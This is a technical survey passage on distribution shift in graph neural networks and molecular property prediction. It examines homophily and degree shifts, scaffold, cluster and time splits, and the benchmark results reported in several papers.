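Homophily varies within graphs as well as between them. In *Demystifying Structural Disparity in Graph Neural Networks*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023) found nodes with high and low local homophily in each of the first four graphs they examined. They compared a GCN, which averages over neighbours, with two MLPs, which ignore the edges. On the homophilous citation graphs PubMed and Arxiv, both MLPs beat the GCN on nodes that shared a class with less than 40% of their neighbours, while the GCN did better on the more typical nodes. On two heterophilous graphs the pattern was mostly reversed, and the GCN did poorly on the homophilous nodes.

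This happens because the network averages the features of a node's neighbours. In the two-class example of feature shift, a node in the first class had a neighbour average of about 0.6 because eight of its ten neighbours shared its class. If only two do, the average is about −0.6, the same as for a typical node in the second class with eight neighbours of its own class. If most training nodes are homophilous, the network learns to assign −0.6 to the second class and misclassifies the unusual node.

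Loveland and colleagues derived a formula for this effect. They considered a linear network that adds a node's features to those of its neighbours, trained on nodes that all have degree d and local homophily h. For a test node with local homophily h + α, the score of the correct class exceeds that of the wrong one by

1 + 2bα, where b = d / (1 + d(2h − 1)).

With d = 10 and h = 0.8, b is about 1.43. The margin is 1 for a typical node, falls to 0.71 at a local homophily of 0.7, and turns negative below 0.45. If the network trains on a graph with h = 0.2 instead, b is −2, so the margin shrinks as local homophily rises and turns negative above 0.45. High homophily therefore does not by itself make a node easier to classify.

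The formula also implies that a moderate departure from the training homophily needn't cause errors, as long as the node's homophily stays on the correct side of 0.45. Mao and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. They sorted test nodes into five groups by how much their homophily differed from that of the most similar training node. Accuracy tended to fall towards the last group, but showed no clear trend across the first three. The decline was more consistent when they also accounted for the distance between the averaged features.

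Some networks keep a node's own features separate from those of its neighbours, and Loveland and colleagues expected these to be less sensitive to unusual homophily. For such a network, the formula becomes b = d²(2h − 1) / (1 + d²(2h − 1)²). With d = 10 and h = 0.2, separating the features reduces the size of b from 2 to 1.62. But at h = 0.8 it increases b from 1.43 to 1.62, so the theory supports the design mainly for heterophilous graphs. The experiments were more favourable to the design. On artificial graphs, networks designed for heterophily had F1 scores up to 0.5 higher than standard ones on nodes whose local homophily was far from that of the whole graph.

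On real data, Loveland and colleagues subtracted an MLP's F1 score from each graph network's score, to account for nodes that are hard to classify from their features. In two homophilous graphs, the citation network Cora and the co-author network Coauthor-CS, this difference was nearly 0.6 lower for the most heterophilous nodes than for typical ones. It was negative for the most heterophilous nodes, so using the edges made predictions for them worse.

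These comparisons used random splits, so the training and test nodes came from the same mixture of homophilous and heterophilous nodes. The disparity can become a distribution shift if the mixture differs between the two sets, but it isn't one here. Mao and colleagues call a difference in homophily between training and test nodes an overlooked form of concept shift. To create this shift, they made separate splits, using the graph's majority node type for training and the minority type for testing.

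| Graph | GCN, random split | GCN, minority test | MLP, minority test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 89.2% | 51.0% | 68.4% |
| Arxiv | 73.0% | 34.9% | 33.2% |
| Squirrel | 58.1% | 32.1% | 24.6% |
| Chameleon | 75.1% | 43.4% | 34.8% |

On PubMed, the MLP beat the GCN by 17 points, which strongly suggests that information from neighbours made the GCN less accurate. On the other graphs, the MLP did slightly or clearly worse. Some of the minority nodes there may be hard to classify with any method. For example, a paper that mostly cites other fields may also use their vocabulary.

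Large differences in homophily also occur naturally. Mao and colleagues measured an average homophily gap of 0.36 between the training and test graphs in Facebook-100, a collection of friendship networks from American universities.

### New degrees and new bases in GOOD

The GOOD benchmark has covariate splits for two other kinds of structural shift. In two citation networks, each test paper has a number of neighbours outside the range seen in training. In the artificial dataset GOOD-Motif, the test graphs have a type of base that doesn't appear in training. In 2022, Gui and colleagues reported these accuracies for ordinary training.

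| Dataset and shift | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Motif, new base | 92.60% | 68.66% |
| Cora, new degrees | 72.27% | 56.30% |
| Arxiv, new degrees | 77.47% | 58.91% |

According to *Score-based Conditional Out-of-Distribution Augmentation for Graph Covariate Shift* (2024), the Motif training graphs have wheels, trees and ladders as bases, the validation graphs have stars, and the test graphs have paths. The motif, which is a house, a cycle or a shape called a crane, determines the label. The 24-point loss shows that the network relied partly on the base.

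Testing on a path may make this worse. If all features are equal, nodes in the middle of a long path have the same d-patterns as nodes on a cycle, so message passing gives them the same representations. The network may therefore treat a long path like a cycle, whatever motif is attached to it. This would be a particular weakness of message passing, and other new bases might cause smaller losses.

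The degree results are harder to interpret because the difficulty of the task can change with degree. In the voting example, the best possible rule based on the votes is 98% accurate when nodes have ten neighbours but only 80% accurate when they have two. The training nodes in Cora's degree split also seem easier than average, because ordinary training scored 69.41% on a random split, about 3 points below the in-distribution score in the table.

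More recent methods still lose accuracy when they move from well-connected to poorly connected nodes. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) compared twelve methods on six graphs, with high-degree nodes as the in-distribution set and the lowest-degree nodes as the test set. GraphMAE, which first learns to reconstruct hidden node features without using labels, had the smallest average drop, at 6.75 points. DeepWalk and node2vec had the largest drops because they represent nodes by their connections alone, which gives them little information about nodes with few connections.

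Guo and colleagues also measured how accuracy varied with degree when they didn't split the data by degree. On the four graphs they highlight, most methods did better on the best-connected fifth of the test nodes than on the least-connected fifth. For GFT, a model pretrained on many graphs for reuse on others, the gap was 14.58 points on WikiCS, a network of web articles, but only 3.62 on a network of photography products. Poorly connected nodes can thus be harder to classify even without a shift. Estimating the shift's own effect on accuracy would require comparing a model trained on high-degree nodes with one trained on nodes of all degrees, using the same low-degree test nodes.

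### Popularity, locality and density

Bazhenov and colleagues based their three splits on situations where people label some parts of a graph before others. The popularity split trains on the nodes with the highest PageRank, since a search engine might label the most visited pages first. The locality split imitates a program that explores the web or a social network outward from one starting point. It uses a version of PageRank where the random walker always restarts from the same node, the most popular one. Nodes that the walker seldom reaches count as distant and go into the OOD set.

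The density split uses each node's clustering coefficient, the share of pairs of its neighbours that are linked to each other. In the four-node graph, it is 1 for a, whose two neighbours are linked, and 1/3 for c, where only one of three pairs is. It is 0 for d, which has a single neighbour. Training uses the nodes with the highest values, so the OOD set contains both nodes with one neighbour and large hubs, whose neighbours are mostly not linked to each other.

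Bazhenov and colleagues trained a three-layer GCN on eight citation, co-author and co-purchase graphs. The table shows the average fall in accuracy as a percentage of in-distribution accuracy. On the citation graph CoraML, for example, accuracy under the locality split fell from 84.47% to 72.13%, a relative drop of 14.6%.

| Share of nodes in the ID part | Popularity | Locality | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
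| 50% | 4.4% | 13.6% | 5.5% |
| 70% | 3.3% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 90% | 6.4% | 1.0% | 10.6% |

With an even split, the locality shift was by far the hardest, though its effect ranged from 1.2% on one co-author graph to 30.9% on a graph of photography products. The order reversed when the in-distribution part grew to 90%. Bazhenov and colleagues explain that the training nodes then cover almost every region of the graph, so few test nodes lie in unfamiliar regions. On four of the eight graphs, accuracy was actually higher on the distant nodes. The popularity and density splits became harder because their test sets now contained only the most extreme nodes. The difficulty of a structural shift therefore depends on both the property that changes and how much of the graph has labels.

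Some of the loss under the locality split may also come from label shift, since that split changed the class proportions most. Under the density split, the training side can be unusually easy to classify. On CoraML, in-distribution accuracy was 93.27% with the density split, compared with 85.80% for popularity and 84.47% for locality. The drop in accuracy under the density split therefore partly reflects how easy it is to classify a node whose neighbours are all linked to one another.

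Bazhenov and colleagues also tested a network that relied less on each node's neighbours, with one fewer message-passing layer and separate treatment of the node's own features. On seven of the graphs, it improved OOD accuracy in five cases and never reduced it under the popularity and density splits. Under the locality split, it did better on three graphs and worse on two. This mixed result makes sense if distant regions also differ in their class proportions or features, because relying less on neighbours would not correct for either.

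## Molecular graphs: testing on unseen scaffolds

A drug-discovery team trains a model on measured molecules, then applies it to unmeasured ones. If the new molecules have different ring systems, the change is mainly a structural shift, though atom types and molecule sizes often change too. A standard test for this is the scaffold split, which holds back every molecule with certain scaffolds for the test set.

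### From a molecule to its scaffold

Guy Bemis and Mark Murcko introduced the usual definition of a scaffold in 1996. To extract the scaffold from a molecular graph without hydrogens, we delete every atom bonded to only one other atom, and repeat until only the ring systems and the chains between them remain.

Diazepam, the sedative sold as Valium, has 20 atoms besides hydrogen. Its seven-membered ring, which contains two nitrogens, is fused to one benzene ring and joined to another by a single bond. Deleting the three atoms outside the rings (a chlorine, a methyl carbon and an oxygen) leaves a scaffold of 17 atoms. RDKit, a widely used chemistry program, keeps an oxygen that is double-bonded to a ring, so its version has 18. Clonazepam, a drug for epilepsy, has different side groups but the same scaffold.

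Alprazolam (Xanax) is structurally similar to diazepam, with the same three rings plus a fourth, but its scaffold counts as unseen even if diazepam is in the training set. Aspirin and ibuprofen are rather different drugs, but they share a scaffold because both reduce to a single benzene ring. Sharing a scaffold is therefore an imperfect measure of how similar two molecules are.

Some researchers use generic scaffolds, in which every atom becomes a carbon and every bond a single bond. Benzene and pyridine, a similar ring with one nitrogen, then have the same scaffold. This gives fewer, larger groups and keeps molecules whose rings differ only in the type of one atom on the same side of the split.

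All molecules without rings share an empty scaffold, because repeatedly deleting the end atoms of a molecule like ethanol leaves nothing. Simple grouping code therefore puts them all on the same side of the train-test split. Few drugs lack rings, but many of the small molecules in FreeSolv, a dataset of hydration energies, do. If the ring-free group goes into training, the test set contains only molecules with rings. Treating each ring-free molecule as its own group would instead spread them over both sides and probably make the test easier.

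### Assigning groups to training and test

*Fragment-Level Graph Encoding for Interpretable Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) follows the common practice of sorting scaffold groups from largest to smallest and assigning whole groups in turn to training, validation and testing. These sets receive 80%, 10% and 10% of the molecules. Because the procedure involves no randomness, other researchers can reproduce the split exactly.

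Sorting by size also fills the test set with rare scaffolds. The BBBP dataset records whether each of 2,039 molecules can pass from the blood into the brain. In *Feature Space Selection and Heterogeneous Effect Estimation for Blood-Brain Barrier Permeability*, Rapolai, Makgai and Arashi (2026) counted 1,102 scaffold groups in the dataset. The largest group contains 137 molecules, and 843 groups contain only one. If the largest groups go into the training set first, the roughly 408 molecules in the validation and test sets all have scaffolds that occur only once, so the test set never includes a series of related compounds.

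Rapolai and colleagues instead shuffled the order of the groups and made 200 different splits, so large groups sometimes ended up in the test set. In *WelQrate*, a collection of drug-screening datasets, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2024) assign to the training set any scaffold that accounts for more than 10% of the molecules, which keeps one common core from dominating the test set.

Largest-first sorting doesn't determine the order of groups of equal size, and the way ties are broken can make a test set unusable. Cheng, Jin and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Conformer Geometry Help?*, sorted generic scaffolds by frequency and got test sets with only one class on BBBP and on BACE, a dataset of enzyme inhibitors. ROC-AUC is undefined when there is only one class, so they used random splits for these two datasets. Class imbalance, which they give as the cause, can't be the whole explanation. About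 75% of the BBBP molecules are positive, and the chance that 204 molecules drawn at random would all be positive is less than one in a trillion trillion. The order of the groups must have been related to the labels. This could happen if the data file lists molecules of the same class together and the code keeps the file's order for ties.

A split called a "scaffold split" can still have some of the same scaffolds in training and test. In the BBBP split of *MolFM-Lite* (2026), 5 of the 32 test scaffolds also occur in training. The paper presents this low overlap as confirmation that the split isn't random, but a correct scaffold split has no overlap.

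### Why new scaffolds cause errors

When chemists find an active molecule, they usually make many variants of it by changing the side chains and keeping the core. These variants often have similar properties, and *Variational Quantum Attention for Molecular Graph Learning* (2026) points out that a random split can put close variants in both the training and test sets. A model can then score well by using the core as a proxy for activity.

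Suppose a dataset has ten cores with 50 variants each. Five of the cores have 45 active variants each, and the other five have only 5 each. A model that recognises the core and predicts its more common class will be right about 90% of the time on a random split. On a scaffold split, it will do no better than chance, because the test cores don't appear in the training data. The training data contain some evidence about what distinguishes the exceptions, but a model can reach 90% accuracy without using it.

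A graph neural network responds to the neighbourhoods of atoms rather than to the core as a whole. As with feature shift, a new core may contain arrangements of atoms that never occurred in training, or familiar pieces that now go with a different label. For example, a ring that occurred mostly in active molecules during training may also be part of an inactive family in the test set. A scaffold split never puts the same core in both the training and test sets, so the link between a whole core and its label can't reverse, but the link between a piece of the core and the label can.

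Measuring some molecules with the new substructures would help with the first problem. For the second, a training set in which the same ring occurs in both active and inactive families would show that the ring doesn't determine activity.

### Unseen and misleading scaffolds in GOOD

GOOD's covariate split by scaffold mainly tests for the first problem, and its concept split mainly tests for the second. Gui and colleagues reported these results in 2022 for a sum-based GIN with a virtual node, trained in the ordinary way (ERM).

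| Dataset and measure | Random split | Covariate, ID | Covariate, OOD | Concept, ID | Concept, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV, ROC-AUC | 80.86% | 82.79% | 69.58% | 84.22% | 72.33% |
| PCBA, average precision | 33.77% | 33.45% | 16.89% | 25.95% | 21.63% |
| ZINC, error (lower is better) | 0.1233 | 0.1224 | 0.1995 | 0.1222 | 0.1306 |

On HIV, the network lost about 40% of its advantage over guessing when the scaffolds were new, and about 35% when the link between scaffold and label changed. On the other two datasets, new scaffolds reduced performance far more than the changed link did. On ZINC, the error rose by 63% with new scaffolds and by 7% when the link changed.

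Average precision on PCBA halved on new scaffolds. This measure is higher when a model ranks active molecules near the top, but it also depends on the share of molecules that are active. Only 1.4% of PCBA's labels are positive, so part of the fall could come from a lower share of active molecules among the new scaffolds. ROC-AUC doesn't depend on this share. The smaller loss on PCBA's concept split is only weak evidence that the network ignored scaffolds, because it must be hard to tie scaffolds closely to the labels of all 128 laboratory tests.

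The HIV results on the concept split also depend on how Gui and colleagues chose the final network. They saved several versions during training and picked the one that did best on a validation set. When that set came from the training distribution, the chosen network scored 65.31% on the shifted test data. When the link between scaffold and label in the validation set also differed from the one in the training data, the score was 72.33%, the figure in the table. On new scaffolds, the choice of validation set changed the score by less than one point (68.86% against 69.58%). A small amount of labelled data with a different link can therefore help considerably when scaffolds are misleading, even if the network never trains on it.

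### The same model on random and scaffold splits

Training the same kind of model on both splits is a direct way to measure how much worse it predicts on new scaffolds. In *Adapting Evidential Neural Networks to Test-Time Neighbor Fusion Improves Molecular Property Prediction*, Gruich, Yao and colleagues (2026) did this with an attention-based graph neural network that predicted how strongly molecules inhibit CDK2, an enzyme involved in cell division, and hERG, a channel in heart cells that drugs should usually not block.

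They also used fingerprints to measure how similar each test molecule was to its nearest training molecule. A fingerprint is a list of 2,048 zeros and ones that records which small substructures a molecule contains. Each substructure covers an atom and its surroundings up to two bonds away, roughly the region a two-layer graph neural network uses to represent that atom. The Tanimoto similarity of two molecules is the number of entries that are 1 in both fingerprints, divided by the number that are 1 in at least one of them. The table gives errors in standard deviations of the training labels.

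| Target | Median similarity, random | Median similarity, scaffold | Error, random | Error, scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDK2 | 0.765 | 0.629 | 0.634 | 0.852 |
| hERG | 0.784 | 0.658 | 0.628 | 0.821 |

The error rose by 34% for CDK2 and 31% for hERG. A model that always predicted the average would have an error of about 1, so the network had explained some 60% of the variation in CDK2 inhibition on the random split and only about 27% on the scaffold split. (These percentages assume that the test labels vary about as much as the training labels.)

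The change in similarity is smaller than these losses might suggest. If two molecules each have 40 entries equal to 1, a similarity of 0.765 means that they share about 35 of them, and 0.629 means about 31. Molecules with different cores can still have the same side chains. Gruich and colleagues made some use of this similarity by correcting each prediction with the measured values of the five most similar training molecules. This lowered the scaffold-split error for hERG from 0.821 to 0.758, recovering about a third of the loss, although it also improved the random-split result from 0.628 to 0.593.

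Simpler models sometimes lose much less. *Budget-Sensitive Discovery Scoring* (2026) reports that the ROC-AUC of a random forest, which averages many decision trees, fell from 0.854 to 0.832 on the HIV data when whole generic scaffolds were held back. Neural networks deteriorated more on the paper's own measure of how well a method selects compounds, and the paper suggests that their learned features are more specific to particular scaffolds. Gui and colleagues' GIN scored about 11 points lower on new scaffolds than on a random split of the same dataset, but they divided the scaffolds differently, so the difference in models may not explain the whole gap.

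The drop from random to scaffold splits varies even more on BBBP. The best random forest of Rapolai and colleagues scored 0.972 on a random split and averaged 0.959 over their 200 scaffold splits. In *Graph Label Alignment* (2026), a GCN scored 0.28 lower on the official scaffold split from the Open Graph Benchmark than on a random split of the same size. The GCN did worse on the scaffold split for five of the six datasets compared, with the largest drop on BBBP.

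Neither BBBP figure is very precise. The GCN result comes from a single untuned run. Rapolai and colleagues trained the random-split models on bootstrap samples, which repeat some molecules and leave out about 37% of the others. The scaffold-split models apparently had the full training sets, so the difference may be larger than 0.013 when both are trained the same way. Their intervals were about 2.4 times as wide for scaffold splits. They attribute this to the smaller number of independent groups, but they used a single test set for all the random-split results, which would by itself make those intervals narrower.

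Even so, losses of 0.013 and 0.28 on the same molecules differ too much for "the scaffold-split score on BBBP" to mean much by itself. The forest benefited from features describing the whole molecule, and its test sets included large scaffold groups as well as rare ones. An experiment that changed only the order of the groups could show how much each of these mattered.

The WelQrate tests compared more kinds of model. On random splits, Liu and colleagues found that performance tended to rise with model complexity, from networks that take a molecule as text, to graph neural networks, to graph networks that use three-dimensional coordinates. On scaffold splits, every model did worse, and the more complex graph networks tended to lose their advantage. A plain neural network given expert-designed molecular descriptors still performed well. Liu and colleagues suspect that the complex models overfit.

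That explanation is plausible, but the scaffold-split comparison relies on few active molecules. Each of the nine datasets contains between about 60,000 and 308,000 compounds, but only 78 to 652 are active. In the dataset with 78, a test set with a fifth of the active compounds would have about 16, too few to detect a modest difference between two good models. The evidence that the advantage shrinks is therefore stronger than the evidence that it disappears.

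These datasets also suggest that chemists' habit of elaborating active cores isn't the only cause of the drop. They come from mass screening, where most compounds were chosen before anyone knew which would be active. The largest has 86,108 scaffolds for 307,660 compounds, an average of fewer than four compounds per scaffold.

### Why the drop depends on the property

Cheng and colleagues compared random and scaffold splits for three molecular properties. ESOL contains solubilities in water, FreeSolv the energy change when a molecule moves from gas into water, and Lipophilicity a measure of how a molecule divides between an oily liquid and water. They used boosted decision trees with only fingerprints as input. The last two columns show the model's error divided by the standard deviation of the training labels in Gruich and colleagues' version of each dataset, which makes the errors roughly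 comparable across the three properties.

| Dataset | Error, random | Error, scaffold | Increase | Relative error, random | Relative error, scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESOL | 1.083 | 1.492 | 38% | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| FreeSolv | 1.701 | 3.107 | 83% | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Lipophilicity | 0.881 | 0.914 | 4% | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The model's error on lipophilicity was barely higher on the scaffold split than on the random split. The relative errors suggest that this is because the model already predicted lipophilicity poorly on the random split and had little accuracy to lose. On the scaffold split, its relative error was slightly higher for lipophilicity than for solubility.

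A measurement by Gruich and colleagues supports this. On their scaffold splits, the typical difference between a test molecule's label and that of its most similar training molecule was 0.54 standard deviations for both ESOL and Lipophilicity. Similar molecules are therefore about equally informative for the two properties when the scaffolds are new. The properties differ in how much the fingerprint model gained from the random split, where the training set included closer relatives of the test molecules.

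FreeSolv is an extreme case, where the fingerprint model was hardly better on the scaffold split than predicting the average. Gruich and colleagues found a median similarity of only 0.20 between a FreeSolv test molecule and its nearest training molecule, far below the 0.63 for CDK2. Small molecules have few substructures, so replacing one group changes a large part of the fingerprint. FreeSolv also has only 642 molecules, which leaves about 64 for testing, and Cheng and colleagues warn that one unlucky split can dominate the average at this size. The 83% figure is therefore better read as a sign of a large effect than as a precise estimate.

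The error on unseen scaffolds depends on the features as well as the property being predicted. A molecule's solubility depends partly on its size, its shape and the surface it exposes to water, which can be calculated for any scaffold. When Cheng and colleagues added 28 such descriptors to the fingerprints, the scaffold-split error on ESOL fell from 1.507 to 1.000, below the 1.083 that fingerprints alone achieved on a random split. PaiNN, a graph neural network that uses three-dimensional coordinates, had an error of 1.717 on FreeSolv's scaffold split, close to what fingerprints achieved on the random one. Much of the fingerprint model's extra error on these two scaffold splits was therefore avoidable. However, adding the descriptors to the fingerprints slightly increased the error on FreeSolv.

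Binding to a protein depends more on a molecule's exact structure than solubility in water does. The molecule has to fit a particular pocket, and a small structural change can abolish binding, which chemists call an activity cliff. Overall size and surface are poor predictors of this fit. A model predicting how well a molecule with a new core inhibits a target like CDK2 may need information about how that core sits in the pocket. Inhibition measurements for molecules with other cores provide only indirect evidence of this.

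### Pretrained models on scaffold splits in 2026

Pretraining could help with new scaffolds because it exposes a model to many more molecules than any labelled dataset contains. Nguyen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *GLACIER*, compared ten existing pretrained models with their own on scaffold splits. They froze each model and trained only a simple classifier on its representations. Averaged over nine classification tasks, the existing models' ROC-AUC ranged from 0.724 to 0.781. ChemFM, with a billion parameters, reached 0.744, while the best version of the much smaller GLACIER reached 0.799.

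On some tasks, the differences between models are small compared with the variation between runs. On E-Sub, the best GLACIER model averaged 0.769 over three runs with a standard deviation of 0.121, while the best and worst averages differed by only 0.075.

Lee, Park and colleagues reported similar results in *Classical structural priors improve neural molecular representations in molecule language models* (November 2026). They tested models pretrained on molecules paired with text descriptions. With frozen representations and scaffold splits, the average ROC-AUC over eight tasks ranged from 0.677 to 0.715. Adding a training objective that made the representations agree better with fingerprint similarity raised the averages to 0.705–0.725. The best score on BBBP was 0.735, far below the 0.959 of Rapolai and colleagues' random forest, though the two studies used different scaffold splits.

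Neither study reports the same pretrained models on random splits, so we can't tell from the scores whether pretraining reduces the drop in accuracy on new scaffolds or raises accuracy in general. Freezing the models may also have lowered the scores, since full retraining could adapt the representations to each task. The test scaffolds are "unseen" only in the sense that the split keeps them out of the labelled training set. The pretraining data may have included the same scaffolds, or even the same molecules.

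## Molecular graphs: dates, assays and chemical distance beyond scaffolds

Whether a scaffold-split score predicts how useful a model will be in a drug project depends on which molecules the project tests next and how it measures them.

In virtual screening, a team ranks a large library of untested compounds and buys or makes perhaps the top hundred. Much of the library may look nothing like the training data. In lead optimisation, chemists modify one promising series, and the model has to rank close relatives of molecules already measured. A team may also train on results from another laboratory or another assay (a test of a compound's activity), and then the labels can shift even if the molecules are the same.

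Critics who find scaffold splits too easy are usually thinking of screening, while those who reply that the alternatives are too hard are usually thinking of lead optimisation.

### Different scaffolds, similar molecules

Practical Cheminformatics' *Some Thoughts on Splitting Chemical Datasets* (2024) shows two molecules that differ by a single atom and have a Tanimoto similarity of 0.66 but different scaffolds. A scaffold split can put one in the training set and the other in the test set, which makes the second molecule's properties easy to predict.

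*Scaffold Splits Overestimate Virtual Screening Performance* (Guo, Hernandez-Hernandez and Ballester, 2024) found that such cases are common in NCI-60, a US government programme that tests compounds on 60 cancer cell lines. Among the 48,416 molecules tested on one line, the two most frequent scaffolds are benzene and pyridine, which differ by one atom. A scaffold split can put all the benzene compounds in the training set and all the pyridine compounds in the test set.

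They argue that this makes the test unrealistic, because screening libraries contain genuinely new structures. They cite an estimate that over 97% of the scaffolds in made-to-order libraries were unavailable in in-stock libraries. But their own example shows that a new scaffold can be almost identical to an old one, so a count of new scaffolds doesn't measure how different the molecules are.

### Clusters in place of scaffolds

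Cluster splits group molecules by overall similarity and keep each group on one side of the split. Butina clustering takes the molecule with the most neighbours above a chosen similarity, puts it and those neighbours in a cluster, and repeats with the remaining molecules. Guo and colleagues prefer to start with UMAP, which compresses each fingerprint into a few coordinates and is designed to keep similar molecules close together. They then merge nearby molecules into seven clusters and use each cluster once as the test set.

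Guo, Hernandez-Hernandez and Ballester (2025), in *UMAP-based clustering split for rigorous evaluation of AI models for virtual screening*, compared four ways of splitting 33,118 NCI-60 molecules. The table gives the average similarity between a test molecule and its nearest training molecule, and the hit rate of Transformer-CNN, a network that reads molecules as text. The hit rate is the share of the model's selected molecules that inhibit cell growth at concentrations below one micromolar.

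| Split | Similarity to nearest training molecule | Hit rate on three of the seven test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.717 | 67.7% |
| Scaffold | 0.625 | 64.5% |
| Butina | 0.417 | 43.6% |
| UMAP | 0.375 | 33.3% |

By both measures, the scaffold split is much closer to a random split than to either cluster split. Guo and colleagues chose these three test sets because the UMAP split leaves more molecules for training in these cases, so a shortage of training data can't explain the UMAP split's low hit rate. But the UMAP test sets are smaller, with 1,801 to 3,762 molecules instead of about 4,731. If the model selects the best 100 from each set, a smaller set contains fewer active molecules to find. With 2% active, for example, a set of 1,801 has only 36, so no model could exceed a hit rate of 36%.

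Their main comparison avoids this problem by pooling the predictions from all seven test sets before selecting the top 100. On the cell line MCF7, the hit rate of a random forest fell from 97% with a random split to 43% with the UMAP split. The hit rate of GEM, a graph neural network pretrained on 20 million molecules, fell from 94% to 67%. The random forest beat GEM by 12 percentage points with Butina clusters but trailed it by 24 with UMAP clusters, so the choice of split can determine which model a team uses.

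The 2024 paper reported a larger drop on another cell line, from about 80% with the scaffold split to 0% with the UMAP split, for both a random forest and a linear model. That paper counted a molecule as selected if its predicted potency passed a fixed threshold. In 2025, Guo and colleagues acknowledged that a fixed threshold often selects too many or too few molecules, so the 0% may be based on only a few predictions.

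They also question the use of ROC-AUC for screening, because it measures the quality of the whole ranking, while a team tests only the top-ranked molecules. Across 300 runs of GEM, the correlation between ROC-AUC and hit rate was only about 0.37, and runs with a ROC-AUC near 0.7 had hit rates from roughly 20% to 80%. Some of this spread may come from the 60 cell lines, which may differ in their share of active molecules.

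The claim that UMAP splits are realistic is the weakest part of the case for them. Guo and colleagues call a split realistic if its test molecules are as far from the training set as the molecules in a real library are. They report this distance for the four splits, but they compare the splits with the ZINC library mainly on a two-dimensional map, where ZINC covers a much wider area than the NCI-60 molecules. A more direct test would be the average similarity between a ZINC molecule and its nearest NCI-60 molecule. If that average were 0.5, the UMAP split would be harsher than screening ZINC.

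Pat Walters, who writes the blog Practical Cheminformatics, agrees that scaffold splits are too optimistic but prefers Butina clusters to UMAP clusters. He objects that UMAP coordinates preserve only part of the similarity between molecules, and that using seven clusters of very unequal size makes scores vary more. He also found smaller differences between splits on a set of solubility measurements. His model's R² (the share of variance explained) was 0.04 lower with scaffolds than with a random split, 0.05 lower with Butina clusters and 0.11 lower with UMAP clusters. In a comment on his blog post, Ballester's group replied that Butina clustering often leaves molecules just outside a cluster they belong to, and that UMAP produces better-separated clusters. Better separation makes a test harder, but it isn't evidence that real projects are equally hard.

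In *Chemical space separation*, Reimer, Do and Green (2026) argue that scaffold and UMAP splits are closer to random splits than most people assume. They averaged the Tanimoto similarity over all pairs of one training and one test molecule. On three of eight datasets, neither split differed detectably from a random one.

However, this average barely changes when a test molecule has a close match in the training set. If a test molecule has a similarity of 0.1 to each of 1,000 training molecules, replacing one of them with a molecule at 0.9 raises the average only to 0.1008. BBBP, which covers passage from the blood into the brain, is one of the three datasets where the average hardly changed. Yet on BBBP, the ROC-AUC of Chemprop, a graph neural network, fell from 0.92 with random splits to 0.77 with UMAP splits.

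Scaffold splits differed more from random splits in datasets with more molecules per scaffold. The rank correlation between the average number of molecules per scaffold and the similarity across the split was −0.88. BBBP has fewer than two molecules per scaffold on average, so randomly assigning its scaffolds to the two sides is almost the same as randomly assigning its molecules.

### What changes in the course of a project

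If the measurements have dates, a team can train a model on the older ones and test it on the newer ones, as it would in practice. Sheridan (2013) found that this time split gave an R² closest to that of real predictions about future compounds. Random splits overestimated R², and splits that held out whole classes of similar compounds underestimated it.

Time splits aren't always easier than scaffold splits, though. *Analyzing Learned Molecular Representations for Property Prediction* (2019) compared them on data that included compounds from the drug companies Amgen and Novartis. It confirmed that both are harder than random splits and found some evidence that time splits are harder than scaffold splits.

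*SIMPD* (Landrum, Beckers and colleagues, 2023) compared the earliest 80% of compounds with the latest 20% in each of 138 Novartis projects, which lasted 5.7 years on average. In the typical project, the later molecules had about 9% more atoms and were more polar and harder to synthesise. They had about 19% fewer benzene rings for their size. The share of active compounds typically rose by 11 percentage points as chemists learned what worked. Features, size, structure and class proportions can therefore all shift within one project.

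Landrum and colleagues then trained random forests on three splits of each project: by time, at random, and by number of neighbours. The neighbour split tests a model on the compounds with the fewest close relatives in the dataset. Random splits tended to overestimate the scores from the time split, and neighbour splits tended to underestimate them. But in some projects even the neighbour split gave an overestimate, including projects where the forest did fairly well on the time split. Chemical distance therefore can't be the only reason later compounds are hard to predict.

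Public datasets rarely have usable dates, so Landrum and colleagues wrote an algorithm, SIMPD, to imitate a time split. It generates many candidate splits and repeatedly alters them, keeping those that best match eight targets. These cover how the molecules' size, polarity, number of benzene rings and ease of synthesis change from the training set to the test set, the share of active compounds in each set, and the similarity of test molecules to one another and to the training set. On the Novartis data, models generally scored higher on SIMPD splits than on the real time splits, but the gap was smaller than with random splits. This test favours SIMPD, because most of the targets came from the same 138 projects.

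These results are compatible with those of Guo and colleagues, because the Novartis projects refined known series and the NCI-60 experiments simulated a search for new ones. The 2023 benchmark Lo-Hi tests these two uses separately. For hit identification, the search for a first active compound, it removes molecules until no test molecule's similarity to a training molecule exceeds a set threshold. *Rigorous Evaluation of Large Language Models for Malaria Drug Discovery* (2026) adopts Lo-Hi on the grounds that scaffold splits can put near-analogues in both the training and test sets.

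A blind challenge is a stricter test than any of these splits. The organisers withhold new measurements until entrants submit their predictions, so nobody can choose a model or a split after seeing the answers. The challenge still tests only the kind of compounds the organisers happened to make.

### Reserving the sparsest and most remote scaffolds

Landrum and colleagues left out "service assays", which companies run on compounds from all their projects to measure properties such as solubility. They consider a random split more reasonable for these assays because the compounds are more diverse and the results lack the strong time trends of a single project. In *Beyond Scaffold Splits*, Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a much harsher test for properties of this kind, with six datasets on absorption, distribution, metabolism, excretion and toxicity (ADMET).

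Their "structural frontier" consists of the scaffold groups that are farthest from the rest of the dataset and have the fewest close neighbours. They describe each molecule by calculated properties such as size and polarity, and represent each scaffold *s* by the median values of its molecules. They then compute

q(s) = ½ rank(r) + ½ rank(d),

where r is the distance from the scaffold to the median scaffold and d is its average distance to the ten nearest scaffolds. Both ranks run from 0 to 1. A scaffold that ranks at 0.9 for remoteness and 0.7 for sparsity scores 0.8. The highest-scoring groups, with about 20% of the molecules, form the test set. The next 10% are for validation, and the remaining 70% for training. The procedure never uses the labels.

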